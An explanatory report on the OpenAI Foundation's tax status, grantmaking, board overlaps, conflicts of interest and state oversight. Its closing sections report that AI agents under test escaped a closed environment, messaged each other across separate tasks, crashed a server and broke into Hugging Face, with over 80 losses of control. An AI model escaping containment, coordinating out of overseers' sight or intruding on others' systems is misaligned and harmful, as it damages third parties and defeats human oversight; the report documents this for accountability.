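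The Foundation started 2025 with $14 million and made $41 million in grants that year, so even those grants required at least $27 million in new cash, unless it recorded some of them before paying them. The source of that money matters for the Foundation's tax status.

### Why it counts as a public charity

An organisation with "foundation" in its name is a public charity if it fits one of the public charity categories. The OpenAI Foundation has qualified through the public support test. The San Francisco Foundation, which OpenAI's lawyers subpoenaed, is also a public charity.

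After the recapitalisation, some commentators speculated that the OpenAI Foundation had become a private foundation. Aprill, a senior scholar in residence at UCLA's law school, disagrees. In *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?*, she explains why it still qualifies as a public charity.

The numbers on the latest return before the recapitalisation support her conclusion. For 2020 to 2024, OpenAI reported $7.69 million in donations, counted all of it as public, and divided it by total support of $8.87 million:

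$$\frac{\$7.69\text{m}}{\$8.87\text{m}} = 86.75\%$$

The threshold for the public support test is one third, and the OpenAI Foundation's result for 2023 was 98.78 per cent. Its 2024 result also covers 2025, the year it received its shares.

The margin is wide but depends on very little money, and donations from 2020 and 2023 make up 99.9 per cent of the public support. OpenAI received a total of $9,110 in the other three years. How the money arrived probably mattered too. If one person had given the $5.0 million of 2023 directly, only $177,000 of it would have counted as public support, and the result would have been 32.1 per cent, just short of a third.

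None of the $167 billion needs to enter this calculation. The Foundation received its shares in exchange for rights it already had, so they should not count as a gift, and total support excludes gains from selling investments. The Foundation could therefore sell $10 billion of shares without changing its percentage. A charity can get almost all its money from its stake in one company and still count as publicly supported.

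Interest and dividends that the Foundation earns after a sale do count towards total support, but never as public support. The test for 2025 drops 2020 and covers 2021 to 2025. Public donations for the first four of those years come to $5.03 million, so without new public donations the Foundation can pass only if total support is no more than three times that, or $15.1 million. Donations and investment income had already reached $6.1 million by the end of 2024. Another $9 million of interest would bring the total to the limit, and $225 million in the bank earns that much in a year at 4 per cent. A grantmaker that pays out several hundred million dollars a year could easily hold that much cash.

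Money from OpenAI's own business would also lower the Foundation's public support percentage. If the company had donated the missing $27 million in 2025, the 2 per cent cap would have applied, and public support for 2021 to 2025 would have been at most about 17 per cent. The Foundation would then have to rely on the "facts and circumstances" test, where its low income from public fundraising would count against it.

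It also has an easy remedy. A $50 million gift from an OpenAI shareholder, made through a donor-advised fund, would restore the percentage to well above a third. The Foundation's status after 2025 may therefore depend less on how many people support it than on how a few large donors route their gifts.

### If it became a private foundation

Aprill also considers what would follow if the IRS classified the Foundation as a private foundation. It would become subject to the payout requirement, the excess business holdings rule and the tax on investment income, each of which would have large effects at the Foundation's scale. Aprill also has concerns about some rules that apply to both private foundations and public charities, which reclassification would not fix.

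**Payout.** Five per cent of $167 billion is $8.35 billion, about 200 times what the Foundation gave in 2025.

| | Amount | Share of $167 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Grants in 2025 | $41 million | 0.025% |
| Grants approved in about eight months of 2026 | $1 billion | 0.6% |
| 5 per cent, adjusted for two months' ownership | $1.4 billion | 0.8% |
| 5 per cent of the full amount | $8.35 billion | 5% |
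| Pledge for health and AI resilience, without a date | $25 billion | 15% |

Comparing 0.025 per cent with 5 per cent is unfair to the Foundation in some ways. It held the shares for only the last two months of 2025, and the payout rule would count them only for those months, which would reduce the requirement for 2025 to about $1.4 billion. A private foundation would also have until the end of 2026 to pay it. And because the shares are hard to sell, the Foundation could not have raised $8 billion in November and December without accepting whatever price buyers offered.

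By early December 2026 the Foundation had paid out several hundred million dollars, according to 凤凰网. Even with these adjustments, it would probably have been well short of the $1.4 billion with less than a month left. The requirement for 2026 would cover a full year and come to at least $8 billion if the shares kept their value. At the pace of its first $1 billion, the Foundation would take more than five years to give away $8 billion.

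**Excess business holdings.** If the Foundation were classed as a private foundation, its 26 per cent stake in the company would exceed the usual limit of 20 per cent. It would have to sell at least six percentage points, worth about $32 billion, and more if directors or large donors also owned shares. The limit applies to voting power, and because the Foundation controls the company, the IRS might put its share of the votes far above its share of the equity. Complying could then mean giving up control, which the attorneys general of California and Delaware relied on when they obtained concessions. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) counts 20 of these concessions.

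OpenAI could argue for an exemption from both rules, because the law makes exceptions for a business that is itself part of a foundation's charitable work. OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone* describes the company as having "the same mission as the OpenAI Foundation". If the IRS agreed that running the company was a charitable activity, the Foundation could keep its stake and might leave it out of the payout calculation. That would be hard to argue for a business which, according to EconoTimes, was taking in about $50 billion a year in late 2026, mostly by selling a product that other companies sell for ordinary profit.

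The 1.39 per cent tax on investment income would cost the Foundation nothing while it kept its shares. If it sold $8.35 billion of them to meet the payout requirement, and nearly all of the proceeds were gain, it would owe about $116 million, almost three times its grants for 2025.

Other duties would have less financial effect but matter more to outsiders. The Foundation would have to publish the names of its donors and of every foreign grantee. It would have to monitor how companies spend its grants, such as the $500,000 OpenAI gave Turnio PBC in 2024 for work on language models in education, health and economics. It would also no longer be able to lobby within the fixed scale of limits it has chosen, although it reported no lobbying costs for 2021 to 2024.

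Congress wrote the 1969 rules for cases much like this one, in which a charity holds a very large stake in a single company and pays out little. The OpenAI Foundation falls outside them because of $7.7 million in donations, about 1/22,000 of its present wealth. Applying all three rules would not clearly be an improvement, because forcing the Foundation to cut its stake to 20 per cent could remove the one owner whose legal duty is to the public. A payout requirement alone would weaken the Foundation's control less, since selling 5 per cent of its stake would reduce its holding only from 26 per cent of the company to a little under 25.

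### Where the money has gone

The Foundation's first large programme was the People-First AI Fund. OpenAI promised $50 million for it in July 2025 on the advice of a commission it had set up to consult nonprofits. In December the Foundation awarded $40.5 million of this to 208 American nonprofits, an average of about $195,000 each. Bloomberg reported that the recipients' work includes technology training for young people, mental health support for veterans and AI literacy. According to Dataconomy, the recipients were small or medium-sized, with annual budgets between $500,000 and $10 million.

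The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that recipients could use the grants however they chose, although OpenAI had asked applicants to propose projects on AI literacy, civic life or economic opportunity. The remaining $9.5 million was to follow on the recommendation of the Foundation's board.

These grants account for nearly all of the $41 million on the 2025 return, leaving at most about $1 million for everything else, including research. In 2024, when the charity gave away less than a fifth as much in total, it spent $6.3 million on AI safety. On these figures, its direct support for safety research almost stopped in 2025, the year it became rich, while the money went to community groups.

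Research was due to return in 2026. The Foundation had already committed $25 billion to curing diseases and to what it calls AI resilience, meaning ways to limit the risks of the technology, but it gave no timetable for spending the money. Taylor, who chairs the Foundation's board, then announced in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that it expected to invest at least $1 billion over the following year. The $1 billion includes the first spending towards the $25 billion, so the two figures overlap.

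| Programme | First priorities | Head |
|---|---|---|
| Life sciences and curing diseases | Alzheimer's disease, open health data, and deadly diseases that attract too little funding | Jacob Trefethen, who had overseen more than $500 million of science and health grants at Coefficient Giving |
| AI resilience | Effects of AI on children and young people, biosecurity, and the safety of AI models | Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI |
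| Jobs and economic impact | Practical responses to changes in work | Not announced |
| Communities | Helping people understand AI and benefit from it | Not announced |

Of these, the programme on the safety of AI models is closest to the research that OpenAI's nonprofit used to fund. It is meant to support independent testing, stronger industry standards, and basic research on preventing safety problems or catching them early. Taylor named no grantees and did not say how the $1 billion would be split among the four programmes, so the share for AI safety is unclear.

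By December 2026 the Foundation had approved $1 billion in grant commitments over eight months and paid several hundred million dollars of it, according to 凤凰网. It had therefore met Taylor's target early if approvals count, but had not yet met it if only payments count. The difference matters to a research group waiting to hire. It also affects what outsiders can check, because a tax return may treat commitments and payments differently.

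Besides the two largest superalignment grants, to Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley, the 2024 return lists $524,000 to Stanford, $518,000 to Harvard, $420,000 to Princeton and smaller sums to eight other institutions, with a purpose for each. Altman signed that return in November 2025, almost eleven months after the year ended. If the Foundation keeps to the same schedule, a similarly detailed list of all its 2026 grants will not become public until late 2027. Until then, the public has to rely on the Foundation's own announcements.

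The Foundation's staff will have much of the say in who gets its money, and three of the five senior appointees Taylor announced came from OpenAI. Zaremba helped found the company, Anna Makanju was a vice-president there before she took charge of the Foundation's work with other nonprofits, and Jeff Arnold, the director of operations, was an early member of OpenAI. Trefethen and Robert Kaiden, the chief financial officer, came from elsewhere. The Foundation was still searching for an executive director.

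The directors above them also had a financial link to the business. According to ProPublica's data for 2024, eight outside directors received between $53,494 and $143,702 each, all of it from related organisations rather than the charity. Fees of that size are ordinary for directors of a large company, but these directors supervised the charity's grants while being paid by the business it controlled.

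### Whether grants from OpenAI's owner can support independent research

The Foundation owns a quarter of OpenAI, so it has a financial interest in what researchers find about the company's products. If a damaging safety report took 1 per cent off the value of OpenAI's shares, the Foundation would lose $1.4 billion, which is more than the minimum it planned to spend in its first full year. The model safety programme is the most exposed to this conflict, because OpenAI's models are an obvious subject for the independent tests it is to fund, and any new industry standards would apply to OpenAI.

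Open interference with results seems the less likely danger. Most of the money for research in 2024 went to universities, whose researchers expect to publish what they find. The conditions on OpenAI's 2024 return are also light, since the charity might ask for a written agreement, periodic reports, both or neither, depending on the grant. A funder who dislikes a paper has little power over a grantee whose money is unrestricted, but could reject its next application.

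A funder's influence on the choice of subjects is harder to guard against. Nearly two thirds of the charity's 2024 grants paid for work on superalignment, the control of very capable AI. This is a serious problem, and many researchers with no connection to OpenAI work on it, but OpenAI also has to solve it before it can safely sell more powerful models. None of the 22 grants' stated purposes mentioned harm to people who already use ChatGPT. A laboratory that depends on such grants may shift towards the questions its funder wants studied, even if nobody at the funder reads its drafts.

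The 2026 plans partly address this objection. The Foundation chose research on how AI affects children and young people as one of its first priorities, and that research could produce findings that embarrass OpenAI. The programme's independence will depend on who designs the studies and whether they can publish without the Foundation's approval.

Smaller organisations are more vulnerable to a funder's influence than universities. A grant of $950,000 can fund a good research project at Carnegie Mellon, but losing it would barely affect the university. The average People-First grant of $195,000 equals 2 per cent of the annual budget of the largest eligible groups and 39 per cent for the smallest. A small charity that hopes for a second grant has reason to hesitate to criticise OpenAI. The timing made this worse, because OpenAI promised the money in July 2025, while the attorneys general were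 still reviewing its restructuring and a coalition of California charities was pressing them to protect the nonprofit's assets. The promise may have been sincere, and it followed advice from a commission that had consulted such groups, but it also gave hundreds of possible critics a reason to stay on good terms with the company.

In OpenAI's view, the link between charity and business is a strength because the Foundation and the company share one mission, and the more the company earns, the more the Foundation can spend on curing diseases and making AI safe. OpenAI's leaders said the restructuring would create one of the best-resourced philanthropic organisations in the world, and they have a strong case on the amount of money. At its 2024 rate of giving, the charity's reserves would have run out in about two more years. The $1 billion approved in 2026 is more than 130 times what it gave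 in 2024, and research on Alzheimer's disease has little to do with whether ChatGPT is safe.

The argument is weaker for AI safety. Although the Foundation and OpenAI share a mission, the Foundation's wealth rises and falls with the reputation of OpenAI's products, so its financial interest conflicts with that mission when a researcher finds something wrong with them. The Foundation could reduce the conflict by letting outsiders choose the grantees. In 2024 OpenAI put $1 million into the AI Safety Fund through another organisation, Meridian Prime, and the Foundation could give much larger sums in the same way. It could also commit money for several years at a time, so that grantees could publish bad news about OpenAI without risking next year's salaries.

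### The comparison with the Novo Nordisk Foundation

Foundations that control large companies are more common in Europe. One well-known example is Denmark's Novo Nordisk Foundation, which controls Novo Nordisk, the drug company that makes Ozempic, and gives money to science and health. It shows that a charity can control a very successful business for decades and still be a respected funder of research.

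In the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the 130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge*, critics of OpenAI note that the Danish foundation has a fully independent board, long-established habits of openness, and large yearly grants that recipients can predict. The OpenAI Foundation's board largely overlaps with the company's, its policy is to release only the documents the law requires, and it has set no dates for its $25 billion pledge. One critic, Aguilar, told the Chronicle that he found it hard to see how essentially the same board could serve a charitable mission and maximise a company's profits.

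Part of the difference comes from the companies' ages. Novo Nordisk is a mature, publicly traded company that pays dividends, so its foundation can plan its giving years ahead. The OpenAI Foundation holds shares in a younger, privately held company and may have to sell some each time it needs cash. The foundation is only in its second year, so it is too early to expect payments as steady as the Novo Nordisk Foundation's.

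The Foundation could still adopt independence and openness now, since neither depends on dividends. It could also publish a schedule for the $25 billion pledge. Spread evenly over ten years, the pledge would come to $2.5 billion a year, or 1.5 per cent of the value of the Foundation's holdings at the end of 2025.

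## State supervision of the OpenAI Foundation

Besides making grants, the OpenAI Foundation is supposed to control OpenAI's business and hold it to a public purpose. The charity's directors tried to use that control in November 2023 and failed. Two years later the attorneys general of California and Delaware negotiated new terms for that control, and by November 2026 California was suing both the Foundation and the company.

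### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman as chief executive. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, Microsoft said it would hire him and Brockman, and he had his job back within five days. Of the independent directors who had voted to remove him, only Adam D'Angelo, head of the question-and-answer site Quora, kept his seat.

*Board Control of a Charity's Subsidiaries* (Aprill, Loui and Horwitz, 2024) argued that people should judge the board's decisions by the charity's purposes, because the board belonged to a charity. Most news coverage had instead treated the dispute as a power struggle at a technology company. The charity owned a small company that ran OpenAI LP as its general partner and also managed the operating company beneath it. The charity therefore controlled the whole business, although its financial interest in the partnership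 was 50 per cent or less. Investors had agreed to this. The operating company's agreement stated that the company might never make a profit and that investors should view their investment "in the spirit of a donation".

The directors owed their legal duties to the charity in light of its purposes, which its certificate of incorporation gave as researching, developing and distributing AI technology that would benefit the public. If the directors believed that Altman was preventing them from checking whether the business served that purpose, they could properly dismiss him even if investors lost money. Helen Toner, a director who left, wrote afterwards that the dismissal was about the board's ability to supervise the company. Aprill and colleagues thought that, on her account, the directors were acting responsibly whether or not they were right about Altman. WilmerHale, a law firm that investigated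 for the new board, later concluded that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal.

The directors gave few reasons in public, so outsiders could not judge how strong their case was. A charity's board also has to consider how its decisions will affect the charity, and this one had no good answer when the staff revolted. Many employees had a stake in the outcome, though, since OpenAI was arranging a sale of employees' shares that valued the business at $80 billion to $90 billion. Although the charity had the legal power to dismiss its chief executive, it had no way to keep the staff and investment, and would have had little left to control without them.

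Nobody outside the board was well placed to help. Aprill and colleagues went through the candidates:

- Delaware's attorney general could enforce the directors' duties, because OpenAI was incorporated there, but the state was "remarkably hands-off" with nonprofits.
- California's attorney general might protect charitable assets in California, but had no say over who sat on the board.
- The IRS could insist that the charity pursue a valid charitable purpose, but generally did not mind whether it was the original one.
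- The former directors might have sued the new board, though Delaware's rules on who may sue for a charity made even that uncertain.

A breach would also have been hard to identify. When a business owes its charitable parent a share of its profits every year, a missed payment is obvious, but a duty to develop AI for everyone's benefit has no set amount. A company could neglect that duty gradually without making any single decision that a court would call unlawful.

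### How the plan to end nonprofit control changed

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the charity's control of the business. The business would become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. The charity would own part of it and spend its money on health care, education and science.

The attorneys general could resist this because OpenAI's control over its business was a charitable asset, and its directors, unlike ordinary owners, could not give it away. OpenAI had pledged that its assets were "irrevocably dedicated" to its mission, according to CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had opened a review in October 2024, when news of the plan first came out. Under Delaware law she represents the beneficiaries of the state's charities,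 and her office considered OpenAI's beneficiaries to be "all of humanity".

In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the charity would keep control after all. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) attributes the change to "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and her California colleague, Rob Bonta. OpenAI was also under pressure from Musk's lawsuit and from former employees and a coalition of charities, who had campaigned against the plan. But only the attorneys general could offer in return a promise not to oppose the restructuring. They gave it in October 2025, after several more months of negotiation.

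Not For Private Gain, a coalition of OpenAI's critics, compared the result with the earlier arrangements. Its main findings were these:

| | Structure from 2019 | Plan of December 2024 | Outcome of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charity's control of the business | Full, down to management | None beyond a minority shareholder's votes | Appoints directors and can block decisions on safety |
| Mission comes before profit | In all decisions | No | Only on safety and security |
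| Charity governs artificial general intelligence | Yes | No | No, apart from the powers above |
| Attorneys general can supervise the business through the charity | Yes | No | Yes, where the charity still has powers |

The states preserved much of what the charity would have lost under the 2024 plan, but it still ended with less than it had before. Not For Private Gain called the outcome a substantial improvement on the plan but still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory". OpenAI says the new structure has "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry".

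### The October 2025 conditions

California and Delaware recorded nearly the same conditions in different forms. Delaware issued a statement of no objection, while California signed a contract with OpenAI, the *Memorandum of Understanding* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025), which neither side can end without the other's consent.

The Foundation controls the company through a special class of shares, called Class N. As long as the Foundation holds these shares, only its board can appoint the company's directors, and the board can also remove them. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell its main assets, or create other shares that carry a vote on directors. The Foundation's board decides whether to give up the Class N shares.

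Shareholders can also remove directors. According to Not For Private Gain, this takes a two-thirds vote, and shareholders other than the Foundation can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. The Foundation's ordinary shares give its appointees some protection. While it owns 26 per cent of the company, its opponents need about 90 per cent of the remaining shares to reach two thirds. If it sold half its stake, they would need about 77 per cent. Shareholders could remove a director who they thought cared too much about the mission, but they could not choose the replacement.

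On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. This goes much further than the usual duty of a public benefit corporation, whose directors may weigh the public purpose against returns. A director who votes to release a dangerous model because a competitor is about to release one therefore violates the company's charter, unless the director can explain how the release serves the mission.

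The rule's scope depends on what counts as a safety question, which the memorandum does not define. Testing a model before release plainly counts, a military contract might, and the price of a subscription presumably does not. Critics regret that the rule does not clearly cover lobbying, where OpenAI's commercial interests could also conflict with its mission.

The Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the Foundation's board, is meant to enforce this duty. It can demand changes to a model or stop its release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. Because the company is legally separate from the Foundation, the memorandum also requires a contract that gives the committee an effective right to approve the company's safety decisions. The public has not seen that contract, or the board resolution of September 2024 that set out the committee's powers.

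The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot be a director of the company, but he can attend all its board meetings and receives the same information as its directors. Within a year, at least one more Foundation director had to serve only on the Foundation's board. The company must give the Foundation the staff, research and technology it reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides.

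The remaining conditions let the states watch what happens:

- The Foundation must give California 21 days' written notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change in the company's mission, a material cut in the rights of the Class N shares, or a move of either headquarters out of California. The notice is valid only if it contains all the material facts.
- California can hire experts to review such a step, and the Foundation has to pay the reasonable cost.
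- Members of a Foundation board committee must be available to meet the attorney general's office twice a year, and senior people from the company every quarter.
- The company must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year.

California would receive notice of a change of control but could not veto it. If it objected, it would have 21 days to negotiate or go to court, and the memorandum sets no penalty for a breach. Even so, the negotiations gave the attorneys general much more information than they normally have about a charity. Of this information, the public will see only the annual report.

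### The health-insurer conversions of the 1990s

California dealt with a similar problem in the 1990s, when several nonprofit health insurers became for-profit companies. The state required them to give the value they had built up as nonprofits to charity. Health Net's conversion in 1992 created the California Wellness Foundation, which started with about $300 million.

Blue Cross of California at first tried something closer to OpenAI's present structure. In 1993 it moved most of its business into a for-profit subsidiary, WellPoint, sold about a fifth of the shares to the public and kept control. It argued that it owed the public nothing because the parent was still a nonprofit. After years of pressure from regulators, legislators and consumer groups, it gave up the full value of its holding, roughly $3 billion. This went to two new foundations in 1996, the California Endowment and the California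 HealthCare Foundation.

Those foundations had their own boards, did not depend on the insurer's managers, and could sell their WellPoint shares and spend the proceeds as they chose. In exchange, they had no say over how WellPoint treated its customers. Under OpenAI's settlement, by contrast, the charity kept its power over the business, but most of the charity's directors also sit on the business's board.

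The 1990s model suits a charity that can pursue its purpose through grants. A health foundation can pay for clinics whoever owns the insurer. OpenAI's purpose is harder to separate from the business because it concerns how the company develops and releases its own technology, and no grant to a university can stop the release of an unsafe model. The states therefore had a good reason to insist that the Foundation keep control of the company, but by letting the two boards overlap so much, they gave up the independence that had made the health foundations credible. They could have asked for both control and independence by requiring the Foundation to keep the Class N shares and choose most of its directors from outside the company.

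The insurer cases also show that a determined regulator can raise the price, since Blue Cross ended up paying far more than it had first been willing to. Orson Aguilar and Catherine Bracy of EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 nonprofit, labour and philanthropic groups, say that no independent appraiser confirmed that the Foundation got fair value for what it gave up. In *We got California to intervene about OpenAI’s corporate switch from nonprofit status* (2026), they warn that a court could still order OpenAI to transfer more shares to the Foundation. However, Jennings's office did hire its own financial adviser, the investment bank Moelis, to analyse the deal. Her announcement did not include the bank's findings, so the public cannot check them. California's promise not to object also depended on OpenAI's assurance that the terms were fair or reasonable to the charity.

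### Directors who sit on both boards

When the new structure took effect, Kolter was the only Foundation director who did not also sit on the company's board. Two bankers, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, joined both boards in July 2026. On 9 September the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the Safety and Security Committee. Christiano is an AI safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI and later advised the US government on testing AI models. The Foundation said he would attend the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer.

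With Christiano, two of the Foundation's eleven directors sit only on its board, and the other nine (82 per cent) also sit on the company's board. He was appointed about six weeks before the states' deadline. California's text refers to a "current" director, which could have meant someone already on the board, but even the critics accept that he meets the requirement. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the first year, calls the appointment the bare minimum and suggests that OpenAI made it for public relations, because it followed a serious security incident in July. Both criticisms may be right, but Christiano is still a stronger choice than the agreement required, since it did not oblige OpenAI to pick someone who had spent his career on the dangers of AI.

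The overlap matters most when the company needs the Foundation's consent. Nine people can propose a step as directors of the company and then approve it as a majority of the Foundation's board. They owe the Foundation a separate duty, and the states require them to take yearly training on the difference. Training can help directors notice a conflict, but they are unlikely to oppose a decision they have just argued for as directors of the company.

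Some overlap between the two boards is useful because directors who know the business can ask better questions, and a wholly separate board might learn only what the company's managers chose to tell it. Kolter and Christiano show that OpenAI can get most of this benefit by letting Foundation directors observe the company's board without joining it. CalMatters asked OpenAI in October 2025 what safeguards would preserve the Foundation's independence, and reported that the company did not respond.

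Some evidence suggests that the committee uses its powers. Kolter testified at the trial of Musk's lawsuit in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and had caused other delays by requesting more data. He said nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026) called this encouraging but noted that OpenAI had not explained when or why the delays happened. Without those details, the delays could reflect anything from a few days of extra paperwork to a real dispute over a dangerous model.

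The coalition was more worried about staffing. By September 2026 the Foundation had hired people to run its grant programmes, but there was no public sign that anyone supervised the company full-time. The committee's members are part-time directors. At the same trial, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, was asked whether the nonprofit had its own staff for AI safety research. He replied that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization".

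Taylor was answering a question about research, so his answer may not reflect how he sees the Foundation's whole role. The Foundation can also borrow the company's employees under the agreement, but they are poorly placed to inspect the company because they would be checking the work of managers who decide their pay and promotion.

In the same review, Not For Private Gain assessed 20 commitments that OpenAI had made to the states. Staff of Encode and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, two of the groups that OpenAI had subpoenaed in 2025, wrote the review, so they were hardly neutral. They rated five commitments as met and three as potentially broken: the duty to consider only the mission on safety, the provision of staff and resources to the Foundation, and the independence of the company's directors. Four were partly met, uncertain or not yet due, including the appointment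 that Christiano's arrival soon settled. They only presumed that the other eight were met, mostly because they had found no public evidence either way.

### Insiders' stakes in companies that deal with OpenAI

Most of the company's directors must be "independent", meaning that they are not employees or managers and have no interest that could compromise their judgement. The company's own board decides who qualifies. On paper this is an easy standard to meet, since Altman is the only director who works for the company. Critics count differently and include business ties, which six of the Foundation's directors had by September 2026. *OpenAI Report Card* and Not For Private Gain list these among others:

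| Insider | Other company | Its business with OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo | Cerebras, a chip maker in which all three own shares | A $20 billion contract, signed about two months after the agreements with the states |
| Altman | Helion Energy, a fusion company in which he has a stake of about $1.7 billion | Talks about buying electricity |
| Taylor | Sierra, which he runs | Builds chatbots with OpenAI's models |
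| D'Angelo | Quora, which he runs | A major customer, through its chatbot service Poe |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi | Global Infrastructure Partners | Partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centres |
| Vélez and Vince | Nubank and BNY, which they run | Customers |

In all, according to the *Report Card*, Altman held more than $2 billion in about nine companies that did business with OpenAI.

Some of these ties are more serious than others. A bank that pays for ChatGPT has little reason to want unsafe models, and its chief executive can probably judge a safety question fairly. Owning shares in a supplier is a bigger problem. Cerebras earns more if OpenAI buys more chips, which OpenAI does if it trains larger models faster. Someone who owns Cerebras shares could therefore lose money by voting to slow OpenAI down for safety reasons.

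A stake does not prove that its owner influenced the contract. Directors often leave the room when a board discusses a company they own part of, and the states required OpenAI to have a conflict-of-interest policy. OpenAI has not published the details, so outsiders cannot tell what the policy requires of Altman or whether he followed it.

The *Report Card* calls the pattern "self-dealing", but the tax-law ban on self-dealing applies only to private foundations, and the company made these deals, not the charity. That is probably why the public learned about them from documents in Musk's lawsuit rather than the charity's tax return. A House of Representatives committee has opened an investigation, and ten state attorneys general have asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates public companies, to look into Altman's investments.

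The Foundation itself has a conflict of interest, even if every director is independent. It will receive additional shares if the company's share value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain argues that this could bias the Safety and Security Committee towards quick releases. The committee is supposed to ignore shareholders' financial interests, including the Foundation's.

### The special shares and a public offering

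OpenAI had filed its first papers for a stock market listing by July 2026. Aguilar and Bracy write that no 501(c)(3) charity has taken a company it controls public before. In principle, the listing need not weaken the Foundation, because its power to appoint directors comes from the Class N shares, not its 26 per cent stake. It could sell all its ordinary shares to fund grants and still choose the board, but it would lose the votes that help protect its appointees from removal.

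New shareholders may find it hard to accept that they cannot elect the company's board and that its directors must ignore their interests on safety questions. Founders of technology companies often keep control through special shares, and investors tolerate this because the founder also gains when the share price rises. The Foundation's directors, by contrast, are legally bound to let the price fall if the mission requires it. EyesOnOpenAI has asked the SEC to delay the listing or attach conditions to it until OpenAI fully discloses such risks.

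The most likely threat to the Class N shares is an agreement between the boards of OpenAI and the Foundation. If bankers told OpenAI that it would raise much more money without the shares, the company could ask the Foundation to give them up or narrow their powers. Nine of the eleven people deciding for the Foundation would also be directors of the company. California would have 21 days to respond to a material cut in the shares' rights. A stock market listing would at least improve disclosure, because US public companies must report significant transactions with their directors and senior managers. Investors would then learn about contracts like the one with Cerebras without waiting for a lawsuit.

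Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, also protects a public purpose through special shares, which are held by its Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trustees have no financial stake in the company and choose their own successors. They can elect and remove some of the company's directors, and Anthropic designed their share of the board to grow to a majority. This makes the trust more independent than the OpenAI Foundation, which shares most of its directors with the business. The trust's powers are narrower, since it has no equivalent of the OpenAI committee that can stop a release, and a large enough majority of shareholders can change its terms without the trustees' consent. Anthropic described the main terms in 2023 but did not publish the full agreement, and the trust is not a 501(c)(3) organisation with a yearly Form 990. Outside enforcement is also weaker because the trust holds no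 charitable assets for an attorney general to protect, although the company and some long-term shareholders can go to court to enforce it.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a closed environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Roughly 700 agents took part in the attack, which lasted about two and a half days. OpenAI discovered that its models were responsible only after Hugging Face reported the intrusion.

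According to Not For Private Gain, there had been warnings as early as May, when staff noticed that agents working on separate tasks were exchanging messages. On 27 June OpenAI's security responders linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI patched it and resumed the tests three days later. The states had tried to shield decisions like these, about whether to continue after a warning, from commercial pressure.

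The known facts don't establish that the company broke its duty to consider only the mission, though critics take the incident as a sign that it may have. Staff can misjudge a risk without thinking about profit, and the duty binds directors, who may never have heard about the messages or the server. A more awkward question is whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warnings. OpenAI has not disclosed this, though it said the committee would oversee the investigation after the incident. If nobody did, the committee's power to halt a model was of little use, and the Foundation would need its own staff inside the company to learn about such problems in time.

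### The actions by Delaware and California

Both states responded. *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026) reported in early November that Delaware's justice department had served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena. The subpoena does not accuse OpenAI of breaking the law. Delaware could use what it learns to enforce the directors' duties to the charity, or decide that no case is necessary.

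California already had an investigation open by July 2026, according to Aguilar and Bracy, who had asked for public records about it. Bonta's office announced an investigation into the incident in September and sent OpenAI a subpoena on 30 September. On 16 November it sued the Foundation and the company in San Francisco. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of testing models it knew to be dangerous without proper safeguards, and of misleading the public about its precautions. It also alleges that OpenAI obstructed the investigation by handing over mostly public material and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI had admitted to the office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The company had publicly disclosed 27 of these incidents, according to Xinhua's *California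 sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

The suit rests on two laws that apply to any business, neither of them charity law. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The law of public nuisance lets the state act against conduct that interferes with rights shared by a whole community, and California argues that OpenAI's experiments endanger everyone who relies on a computer connected to the internet. A breach of charity law could in principle count as an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law, but the state's case as presented concerns dangerous testing and misleading statements, so California could have brought much the same suit against a company with no charitable parent.

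California wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices, remove the danger and surrender any profits from those practices. It also seeks a penalty of up to $2,500 from each defendant for every violation of the Unfair Competition Law. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, each defendant would owe at most $200,000, but the total could be far larger if it counted every customer OpenAI had misled. Any penalty the Foundation paid would come out of charitable assets, which the attorney general is also responsible for protecting.

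OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit singles out the company over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards, and that it would keep working with the attorney general's office (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Models from Anthropic and Meta also broke into other organisations' systems during tests, which supports his point about the rest of the industry. But OpenAI had made safety commitments to California that its competitors had not, and its incident involved far more coordination between agents.

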